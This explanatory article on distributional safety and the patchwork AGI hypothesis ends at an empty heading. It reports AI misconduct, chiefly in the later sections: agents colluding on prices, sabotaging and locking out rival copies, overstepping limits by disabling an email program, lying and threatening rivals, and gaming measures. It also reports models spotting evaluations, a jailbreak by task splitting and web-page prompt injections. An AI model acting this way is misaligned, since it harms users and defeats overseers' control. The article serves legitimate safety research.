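# Distributional safety: measuring and reducing AI risk across whole populations

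## Safety measured one model at a time, and what a population is

Distributional safety is an approach to AI risk that measures and reduces harm across a whole population of AI agents, deployments or users, in addition to testing each model. Its main claim is that AI systems can together cause harm that nobody would have predicted from testing them one by one.

The term "distributional safety" comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). They observe that most AI safety methods apply to a single powerful system. Developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers or a written set of principles, or they read the reasoning it writes out as it works. These methods would suit a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do any task people routinely do) first arrives as one system from one institution,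 which could test and fix it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it quite plausible that general capability will instead arise from many specialised agents working together, which they call patchwork AGI. They would still use single-system methods to make each agent meet minimum standards, including alignment, resistance to attack and a reliable off switch, before it may interact with other agents.

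### How a developer clears a model for release

Model-level evaluation means testing one model, usually before release, for dangerous capabilities or bad behaviour. Large developers follow a settled routine. The company tests a new model for a short list of dangerous capabilities and compares the results with thresholds set in advance in its public safety framework. It then adds safeguards to match, releases the model, and publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

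The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must first meet a higher standard of protection, and it judges for itself whether it has done so.

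GPT-6.2 went through this routine in November 2026. It is a pair of models, Astra for the most complex projects and the lighter Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the two together, including capability tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, threat models, and safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the main results. In one internal test, the models tried to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. Astra got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In an evaluation by the firm Irregular, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

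OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains, for the earlier Astra, that a Critical cybersecurity rating means a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company then tightened its default limits on risky cybersecurity requests, conceded that this would hinder some legitimate research, and released both models to paying users.

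Anthropic also assesses safety one model at a time. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, which is roughly the risk that a model pursues goals its developer never intended, with grave results. Some assessments rely heavily on comparison with an older model. Two months later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that the new model showed no new worrying properties. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarizes capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards separately for each model.

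Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known problem with these tests: models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Distributional safety has the same problem because it builds on the same tests. Its own, separate objection is that even a perfect test of one agent alone would leave out what the agent does to others and what they do to it.

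Developers do look beyond the individual model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming tool, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is a frequency over a set of tasks, the kind of measure a distributional approach needs, but it still describes a single model. If the new model does three times as many tasks as the old one, half the rate of misbehaviour per task produces one and a half times as much misbehaviour in total.

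Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. The version for general use has extra restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's decision to release the same model in two forms suggests it accepts that the risk depends partly on the setting in which people use the model.

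### Agents, and the costs they leave to others

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools with limited human intervention. It might search the web, run code, write to a database or pay a bill. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, even if they never exchange messages. Tomašev and colleagues describe two forms. In one, which resembles a company, agents form a group that acts as a unit. In the other, which resembles a financial market, each agent follows its own incentives and information, and a price may be the only thing that connects them.

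An externality is a harm that an interaction imposes on parties outside it, such as smoke from a factory. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database from which many agents fetch text to help with their tasks. One agent fills it with unverified summaries and near-duplicates, so retrieval becomes less accurate for all the other agents and each of their queries takes more computing. That agent may still have finished its own task. A tester who gave it a private database would see the completed task and some untidy notes, but not the effect on other agents.

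Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundant entries can also be harmless, or even useful. Model-level evaluation cannot establish whether the agent did any harm, because that depends on who else was using the database and what for.

### Three kinds of population

"Population" can mean three different things here, and a finding about one of them need not carry over to the others.

A population of interacting agents is the most obvious case. The agents may come from different developers and serve different owners, and the danger comes from how they interact. For example, economists have shown, in work that Tomašev and colleagues cite, that sellers' pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, just by observing the market, so buyers pay more. A developer who tests one pricing agent by itself can't find this behaviour, because the agent has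 no other seller to collude with.

A population may also consist of copies of one model, running in many places for many owners. The copies may never affect one another, but they share the model's weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues describe traps in which an attacker hides instructions in a public web page. An agent that fetches the page treats the text as trustworthy and follows the instructions, which might be to send away its user's private data or authorise a fraudulent payment.

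Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tries 100 such traps on a model before release and the model resists 99. For one agent that meets one trap at random, the risk looks like 1%. But an attacker who finds the trap that works can put it on a popular page, where it will probably work on most of the copies that read it. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, data or design. How often the copies fail together has to be measured, since they may run with different tools and instructions. The developer's test gave an accurate average over the 100 traps, but it didn't measure the risk to the copies' owners when many copies meet the same trap.

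Similarity between agents can also be useful. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents built on the same base model may conflict less, which makes it easier for them to coordinate. That coordination can be helpful or harmful, depending on what the agents coordinate to do.

The third population consists of people: the users of a system, who may each talk to it alone and never interact with another agent. With enough users, even a very small rate of failure can produce many cases. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users in the autumn of 2026, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, for example by encouraging a person in crisis to hurt themselves. A developer who examines 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of finding a case. If each of the 1.2 billion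 users held one conversation a week, about 1,200 conversations would go badly wrong every week.

Developers also search for failures deliberately. The October update in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental-health benchmarks in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers, which has a better chance of finding a rare failure than a random sample does. This can show that a failure exists but not its prevalence, meaning the share of users or interactions in which a harm occurs in a given period, because simulated users who push for bad answers don't represent the public. Figures on prevalence are scarce in general. Bengio and colleagues find that harms from scams, blackmail and intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

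One deployment can belong to more than one of these populations. If a software company runs fifty instances of the same model as a programming team, they are both copies and interacting agents. The company has to worry about a blind spot they all share and about how they affect each other's work.

### Two senses of "distributional"

Tomašev and colleagues use "distributional" to refer to capability. A group of agents can have an ability that no single member has, because one agent can search, another can read documents and a third can run code. This matters for the thresholds in the safety frameworks. A developer that tests agents individually may correctly find that each of four agents falls well below the threshold for a dangerous capability, but miss that the four together exceed it.

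The word has a statistical meaning in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), which presents a simulation framework called SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems). Aiersilan and Savitt treat safety as a statistical property of all the interactions in a system, and they object to sorting each interaction into "safe" or "unsafe". In their model, every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which, so an evaluator estimates a probability from indirect signs.

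Suppose the evaluator is 60% confident that an interaction is beneficial. If the system labels it "safe", the record omits the 40% chance that it is harmful. That may not matter much for a single interaction, but out of a thousand with the same score, we should expect about 400 to be harmful, and the log will list all thousand as safe. SWARM therefore keeps the probability, which Aiersilan and Savitt call a soft label, and uses it to compute its measures of harm. The estimate of 400 holds only if about 60% of interactions that score 60% turn out to be beneficial.

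Aiersilan and Savitt cite the DeepMind work as a starting point, and in a network of agents both meanings will often apply at once. But one can apply without the other. A chatbot with a billion separate users has a distribution of outcomes, some of them terrible, without any capability being spread over a group. A small team of agents might assemble a dangerous capability through exchanges that each score as harmless, and averaging those scores would not reveal the danger. A measure built for one meaning can therefore miss the risk described by the other.

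Neither sense refers to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use, or to distributive justice, which concerns who ought to get what.

### From the members to the whole

Both senses lead to the same question: when does knowing that every member is acceptable tell us that the population is acceptable?

In the easy case, the members of a population behave the same way together as they did when tested alone. If there are *N* members and each caused an expected harm of at most *ε* when tested, the expected harm of the whole population is at most *N* × *ε*. Testing each member alone is then enough, provided that this total is acceptable and we care only about expected harm.

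Each of those conditions can fail. The pricing agents behave differently around other agents. With a billion users, *N* × *ε* may be intolerable even though *ε* looked negligible in the lab. An average can also hide the timing of failures. If a thousand copies of a model each fail on one day in a thousand, the average is one failure a day, whether or not the failures coincide. There is roughly one failure a day if the copies fail independently, but if they all share a flaw and the same event triggers it, nothing happens for years and then all thousand fail together. A hospital network or payment system that copes easily with one failure a day might not survive a thousand at once.

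The inference can also fail in the opposite direction, because a population may be acceptable even when some of its members are not, if other members check them or rules limit what they can do. Tomašev and colleagues draw on this possibility when they suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers could regulate visible transactions between agents and would depend less on understanding the inner workings of an opaque mind. They were writing about large future networks, not the agents of 2025, so their suggestion remains a conjecture for now.

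## The patchwork AGI hypothesis and the research programme built on it

Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs, Krier and Osindero set out the patchwork AGI hypothesis in December 2025 and have since revised it. The hypothesis is that a network of specialised agents may become generally capable before any single model does.

They illustrate this with four agents that can produce a financial analysis together, though none of them could do it alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and the company's filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from those filings, and agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

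A financial report is a long way from general intelligence, of course. The argument that a bigger network could get there goes roughly like this:

1. Agents differ widely in what they can do.
2. For most tasks a cheap specialist is good enough, and a frontier model (one of the most capable and expensive available) costs more than its extra quality is worth.
3. Shared protocols let agents find each other and hand over work.
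4. So a network may become generally capable before any of its members does.
5. So it isn't enough to align each agent separately.

People can check the claims about skills, prices and protocols now, because they concern the present. Most of the room for disagreement is in the step from these claims to general capability.

### Skills, prices and protocols

*Position* (2026), a paper that presents agent systems as a foreseeable route to AGI, points out that no single model leads on every benchmark, even though data and computing power keep growing. It concludes that a system which splits up a task and sends each part to a suitable agent has an advantage over a single model that keeps getting larger. The benchmark results are good evidence that agents differ, but weak evidence that they need each other, because a model that came second on every test might still be good enough at all of them.

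Access is a better reason to expect the differences to last. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a call for research proposals, describes the specialised systems in the DeepMind argument as having different access to tools, data, memory and resources. However capable a model is, it can't read a hospital's records without permission. An agent inside the hospital and an agent at an insurer would have different abilities even if they ran on the same model, and better models wouldn't change that. A network that pools its agents' access mainly gains the use of more tools, data and other resources, rather than more intelligence, but those may be all that a harmful project lacks.

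The claim about prices leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each of the four specialists for the financial report costs 5 cents, and one general model that does everything costs $1. Each specialist gets its part right 95% of the time, and the general model gets the whole report right 90% of the time. If any one mistake spoils the report, and the specialists' mistakes are independent, the group produces a good report only about 81% of the time. The specialists cost only 20 cents a report, but if every bad report costs $20 to fix, the average total is $3.91 for the specialists and $3.00 for the general model.

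Cheap specialists are therefore the better choice where mistakes do little damage or are easy to catch. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models' prices fall a lot, but that saving won't cover much checking. Buyers with a lot at stake may well prefer one general model. This is somewhat reassuring, but not about attackers, who can tolerate failures and try again.

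The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to data sources. Another, A2A, connects agents to each other. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, Elsie Jang summarises the DeepMind view that the spread of such protocols may matter as much as any individual agent's ability, because they let a network discover and combine skills.

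The protocols exist, but the market they are meant to support has barely begun. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, most multi-agent systems today are teams of agents run by one person or company, and networks of agents with different owners are only starting to emerge. Tomašev and colleagues accept that adoption could be slow, as with earlier technologies that raised productivity only after firms had reorganised around them. They also worry that connecting an agent could become almost free, and that the network would then grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

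Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, suggests how fast that growth could be. By Jang's account, over a million agents registered within days, and they were soon swapping technical skills and drafting a constitution. She denies that Moltbook is a patchwork AGI. Its members are overwhelmingly copies of the same Claude model running through the same software, so what looks like a shared culture could be one model's habits repeated many times. Moltbook is evidence that agents will fill a network quickly once it exists, but not that they will be more capable together than they are individually.

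### The network or the model first?

A network that includes the best available model can hand it every task, so, if we ignore coordination overhead, the network can do at least as much as that model. It must therefore become general no later than the model does. The importance of patchwork AGI depends on how long the gap between them lasts. If a single general model follows a week later, patchwork AGI will have little practical importance, but if it takes ten years, most of the work of making AGI safe will have to happen in networks. We can infer little about the length of the gap from the claims about skills, prices and protocols.

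Single models have progressed enough that the gap may be shorter than it looked in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. With horizons that short, splitting a week's project among many agents was an obvious way to get it done. The best models now have horizons many times longer than three hours, so one of them can do much more of the project alone.

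This only partly weakens the case for patchwork AGI. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in one field, not the range of things it can do. A model that can program for days at a stretch may still be poor at something else, and it can't open the hospital's records.

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* gives another reason to expect the single system. A developer can train all the parts of one system to work together, while separate agents have to work out how to cooperate. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. But he also sees an advantage for the group, which could reorganise itself to improve the flow of information, since people have found it much easier to improve how they work together than to improve their brains.

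Ngo's essay also gives the best reason to think this work would still matter if a developer trained a single AGI. The developer would have strong incentives to run many copies and connect them so that they could share what they learn, which would create a group anyway.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a report from the UK AI Security Institute on tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Instances of the model coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An evaluator who treated each run as a separate test of a separate agent would have been mistaken.

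However, copies of a general model are not a patchwork. Ngo distinguishes a network of services, each trained for a different task, from a collective of similar members that are each generally intelligent and can swap roles. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the coordination of many AGI agents as a plausible route to superintelligence. They might form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members. In that scenario the general agents exist before the collective, which reverses the order that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

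Anyone who makes the reply about copies can therefore keep the conclusion that safety work has to cover groups, but has to give up the claim that general capability will first appear among agents that individually lack it. Tomašev and colleagues can accept this, since they write that research on aligning groups of agents is crucial whether AGI first emerges as a patchwork or as a single entity. That seems right, and it means the research programme depends much less on the hypothesis than one might expect from the original argument.

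The choice of safeguards depends on whether each agent has all the skills needed to cause harm. If agents are dangerous only in combination, a rule separating the agent that runs code from the agent that reads private data removes the dangerous ability. If every agent is a copy of a general model, each can do both jobs, and the rule protects us only as long as nobody gives one copy both sets of permissions.

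### Objections to the idea of a patchwork

Few people have criticized the hypothesis directly. Jang, who is sympathetic to it, says a single dominant system is still entirely possible, since models keep improving with scale and a few companies hold most of the computing power. Other objections come from people discussing other topics.

There may be no fact about whether a system is one AI or many. A commenter on Ngo's essay argues that many real cases will be ambiguous mixtures, and suggests testing them by cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still pursue goals. The four agents in the financial example would probably pass as separate agents, since agent B could go on searching without the others. A general model that starts temporary copies of itself to handle parts of a job is harder to classify. This is a practical problem for testers as well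 as a philosophical one, because what they count as "the system" determines what they test.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) rejects the objection that a collection of specialists isn't general intelligence, however many tasks it covers. It argues that human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields, so denying that an "archipelago" of narrow experts is intelligent would exclude most human achievement too. The paper describes a hypothetical collection of millions of modules, each with a specialty such as diagnosing retinal diseases, planning supply chains or reading legal documents.

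The point about experts is fair, but it leaves out tasks that no module covers. A human expert can usually learn a new job, at least passably, while a patchwork system needs somebody to build another module. Tomašev and colleagues would say that the agents can break an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. Experiments are needed to test whether that works for most new tasks. If it doesn't, the network would have a broad range of skills but wouldn't be general.

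They also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Ngo compared a collective with an equally capable single system and couldn't decide which was safer. Members of a collective have to send each other messages, which people might be able to read, but nothing forces the agents to communicate slowly or in plain language. The same commenter adds that if we limit the size of the messages, the agents will compress them until they look like noise. Members may have conflicting goals, which could make the group less single-minded, but competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. A collective is also harder to retrain, because it's difficult to tell which member was responsible when the group succeeds or fails at a task.

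### Networks that hire people

Tomašev and colleagues allow that a patchwork AGI could include people as integral parts of its network, performing narrow tasks, perhaps without knowing what the tasks are for. The network might pay someone to phone a supplier or collect a parcel, for instance. Jang points out that many organisations already mix human and AI work, and that no one monitors what the combination can do.

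This makes the hypothesis hard to define precisely. A large company and its staff can together do almost any task that people routinely do, yet nobody calls that an AGI. Counting the human contributions would mean that AGI arrived long ago, but excluding them would rule out a network that can do everything except a minor task such as signing for a parcel.

One way to handle such cases is to ask what the network would lose if the people left. If it could no longer plan or judge its own results, the people were supplying most of the general intelligence. If it lost only someone to carry out tasks, and could hire a replacement the next day, it seems odd not to call the network an AGI. Many cases will fall in between, such as a network that relies on one human expert for its hardest decisions.

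For safety, it may matter more whether any of those people could notice a harmful project and refuse to help. Employees act as a check on companies partly because they can see what the company is doing. Someone who sees only one small errand can't act as that check. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 got round Claude's safeguards in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. There's no obvious reason this wouldn't work on people too, so having humans in a network doesn't guarantee human oversight.

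A developer who tests a group of agents without giving them money to hire help will underestimate what they could do outside the lab.

### How anyone would know it had arrived

According to Tomašev and colleagues, a patchwork AGI that formed spontaneously might go unrecognised at first, which they consider a significant risk. No company would announce it, because no company would have built it. They propose three signs to watch for:

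- Coalitions of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone.
- The hardest task that the network can solve keeps getting harder.
- Dense sub-networks of agents form and remain stable.

The proposal gives no numerical values for these signs, so readers can't tell how often counts as "routinely", how fast the hardest task has to grow, or how dense a sub-network has to be.

Each sign can also have an ordinary explanation. The four agents in the financial example already meet the coalition condition for one kind of problem. The hardest task a group can complete might get harder only because one member switched to a better model. A dense and stable sub-network might consist of the accounting agents of ten firms that do business with each other every month.

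An observer could rule out some of these by comparing the network with its best member on the same tasks. Suppose the hardest task the network can solve would take a skilled person 40 hours. If its best member can manage 35-hour tasks alone, most of the ability belongs to that member, and model-level evaluation would have come close to finding it. If the best member can manage only two-hour tasks, the network contributes nearly all of the ability. This comparison requires testing the members separately and retesting them whenever they change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that even keeping track of the members is difficult, since agents may disappear and restart, copy themselves or act through proxies.

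*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic problem by arguing that a system is general only relative to a particular mix of tasks and a budget of resources. It also argues that a small change in the mix can make the system fail. On this view, no single event turns a system into an AGI, and a prediction of when AGI will arrive has no formal meaning unless it specifies the tasks.

That may be too strict for ordinary conversation, since people talk usefully about recessions without agreeing on a definition. But somebody has to decide in advance when an alarm goes off. A network could look general on office work and fail badly once laboratory work was included, so anyone who wants to measure the three signs will first have to choose the tasks and justify that choice.

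### Where the idea came from

In Jang's short history, most serious thinking about very advanced AI focused for decades on a single system that outstrips everything else. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called such a dominant agent a singleton. In 2019 Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at an Oxford institute, proposed an alternative in his report "Reframing Superintelligence". He expected superintelligent capability to come from many specialised services, each with a bounded task, that together could do more than any one system. This is usually called Comprehensive AI Services.

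Drexler thought this future both more likely and easier to govern than one with a singleton, and Tomašev and colleagues agree on both points, though more cautiously. Drexler also warned that linked services could develop unintended and risky behaviour resembling that of a single agent. This risk was a caveat to his fairly hopeful picture, but it has become the main concern in the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

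A second line of work, cooperative AI, studies how AI systems with different owners and goals can work together, and what happens when they don't. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) sort the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, depending on the agents' incentives. They list seven factors that make these failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and "emergent agency". Emergent agency is close to the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but Hammond and colleagues treat it as one risk factor among several, and their classification doesn't depend on how AGI arrives.

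Tomašev also led an earlier 2025 paper on "virtual agent economies", markets in which AI agents trade with one another. *From AGI to ASI* cites it for the idea that decisions agents make for local reasons can add up to a higher-order intelligence. Distributional safety adopted the marketplace from that work as its main setting, so most of the safeguards Tomašev and colleagues propose are rules for a market.

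### What followed in 2026

The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper "some of the most important work of our time" in *Séb Krier, continued*, though the post contains little more than the abstract and that remark.

The DeepMind paper ended by calling for test environments, oversight mechanisms and regulatory principles. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues gave the first detailed response in *Institutional AI* (January 2026), writing that they "answer this call". They propose a governance graph, which is a public record of what agents may do and the sanctions they face for breaking the rules.

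Their reasons differ from those of Tomašev and colleagues. They identify three problems with current alignment methods, two of which concern individual models. A model may acquire goals its developer never intended, and it may disregard its safety training when that training conflicts with those goals. Only the third problem, in which individually aligned agents drift into collusion, comes from interaction. They also say their argument holds whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

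*Institutional AI* keeps the conclusion of the DeepMind argument but replaces most of its premises. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to be reliable before it enters the market. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that training can guarantee this once agents are capable enough to deceive, so they want outside rules that make good behaviour the agent's best option even if training has failed. Readers who find patchwork AGI far-fetched could still accept this argument, but they would have to accept a fairly pessimistic view of training.

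The largest sign of interest so far is money. On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. DeepMind issued it jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. It invites academic and independent researchers to work in four areas:

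- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces;
- the science of agent networks, including how collective capabilities emerge and how networks fail;
- the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments;
- methods to monitor and control groups of agents already in use.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says three papers inspired the call: the DeepMind paper, the report by Hammond and colleagues, and an ARIA document on how agents could make secure contracts without intermediaries. Projects last one or two years and can receive up to $300,000 in the lower tier or $1 million in the higher one. The fund could pay for ten projects at the $1 million maximum. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the results in the autumn.

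Google DeepMind acknowledges in the announcement that there are not yet tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the abilities of large groups of agents. Six months earlier, its researchers had argued that AGI might first arrive through such a change.

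## How agents that pass alone fail together

Collective risk, in the strict sense, is harm that arises from interaction between agents and that tests of each agent alone do not reveal. If fifty agents each delete a file they should have kept, that is not a collective risk, because the harm needs no interaction. Nor is it a collective risk if an agent sends out passwords whenever another agent asks for them, because a tester could find the problem by playing the second agent.

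An experimenter can measure the harm due to interaction as *H*(together) − *H*(apart), where *H*(together) is the expected harm when a set of agents can affect each other as they work on their tasks, and *H*(apart) is the expected harm when the same agents do the same tasks with no contact. The difference is negative if the agents catch more of each other's mistakes than they cause. Whether single-agent tests would have revealed the harm depends on the tests, so a risk can stop counting as collective when somebody invents a better test.

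The Cooperative AI Foundation says that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. It cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents may not accept correction from people even when each of its members does.

Harm of this kind can come from collusion, failed coordination, errors that pass from agent to agent, or conflict between agents with different tasks. The best recent experiments on all four are in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports tests on groups of Claude models. The groups were usually copies of one model in an artificial setting, so the agents may have behaved more alike than agents would in a real market or office.

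### Collusion

Agents collude when they cooperate at somebody else's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. A seller who cares only about the next sale should undercut the others, which pushes prices down towards the wholesale price. But when the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

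Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but that is harder to judge because competition also drives sellers towards the same price. Matching is a sign of collusion only if the price stays well above cost, and Anthropic's account does not give the prices.

As with the simpler pricing algorithms mentioned earlier, a tester can't find this collusion by testing one seller alone. Adding a scripted rival that always undercuts wouldn't help much, since collusion needs a rival that can stop undercutting. The tester would also have to measure what buyers pay, because the sellers are doing well.

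### Failed coordination

Agents can also do damage without trying to work against anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

An agent that sends 30 requests a second to an otherwise idle system will probably get its jobs through quickly, so a tester might well give it a high score. Problems arise when other agents do the same, which is more likely if they are all copies of one model.

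Groups can also make bad decisions. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know that Alice has the better degree, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Bob. Taken together, the facts make Bob clearly the better choice, but if the agents discuss only what they all know, they will choose Alice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Anthropic ran 400 such tasks per model with groups of four agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts point to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent tested alone with the full file would therefore show excellent judgment, but the test wouldn't show whether it mentions a fact that only it knows, or keeps raising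 it when the others already agree.

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning fixed roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The harm was mostly wasted work, but the experiment shows that an agent's skill at programming alone is a poor predictor of how well it works in a team.

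### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An agent may believe another agent's mistake, act on it and pass it on. Anthropic measured the first part by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. When Anthropic raised the rate of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

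Because the scouts were scripts, this was a test of one agent. A developer can therefore measure how gullible an agent is without building a population, but can't learn this way how far an error will spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that each misled agent repeats a false report to three others. If each of those accepts it 30% of the time, a misled agent misleads 0.9 others on average, and the error dies out. At 40%, it misleads 1.2 others, and the error can spread through most of the network. The difference between 30% and 40% would look minor in a test of one agent.

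Making agents more suspicious could reduce this problem, but Anthropic argues that it would worsen the hidden-profile failure, and that making agents more trusting would do the reverse. The agent with the scouts had to stop trusting one unreliable source, whereas the hidden-profile groups had to trust one member who disagreed with everyone else. People rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe, and agents don't yet have an equivalent.

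In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in a less controlled setting. They ran six agents on two servers of the chat service Discord, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and a lasting memory, and could run commands with almost no restrictions. Most also handled email. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to break them.

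Most of the failures in the paper's eleven cases needed only one agent and a person. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave away private information. One agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. A careful tester could find such faults by having a stranger talk to a single agent.

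The clearest exceptions are the agents that passed unsafe practices on to other agents and those that spread a libellous claim within their community. Both failures require at least two agents. Contact between agents could also help. Shapira and colleagues list a failed attack in which agents coordinated over a suspicious request.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked independently even when told to. The study is therefore better evidence about agents in a busy chat room than about large groups of agents that run themselves.

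### Conflict between agents with different tasks

In an experiment on conflict, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some an agent first took control by force before giving it up.

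An agent given the job alone would have nobody to sabotage and would probably rewrite the program. A tester could add a script that keeps undoing the agent's work, which might well reveal a willingness to sabotage. But this test wouldn't show whether two such agents would escalate or make peace, because that depends on how each responds to the other.

Even a truce may not be what the users want. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which programming language was best. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the two losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set. If those users had good reasons for their instructions, the peaceful outcome failed two of the three users.

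The Cooperative AI Foundation sees a trade-off for developers. An agent trained to cooperate may abandon its own task too readily when a group asks, while an agent trained to resist others may cling to its task and provoke conflict. As an example of the second, the foundation cites Anthropic's training of Claude to withstand hostile agents. In a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business training out of Opus 4.8.

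### Whether groups can do more than their members

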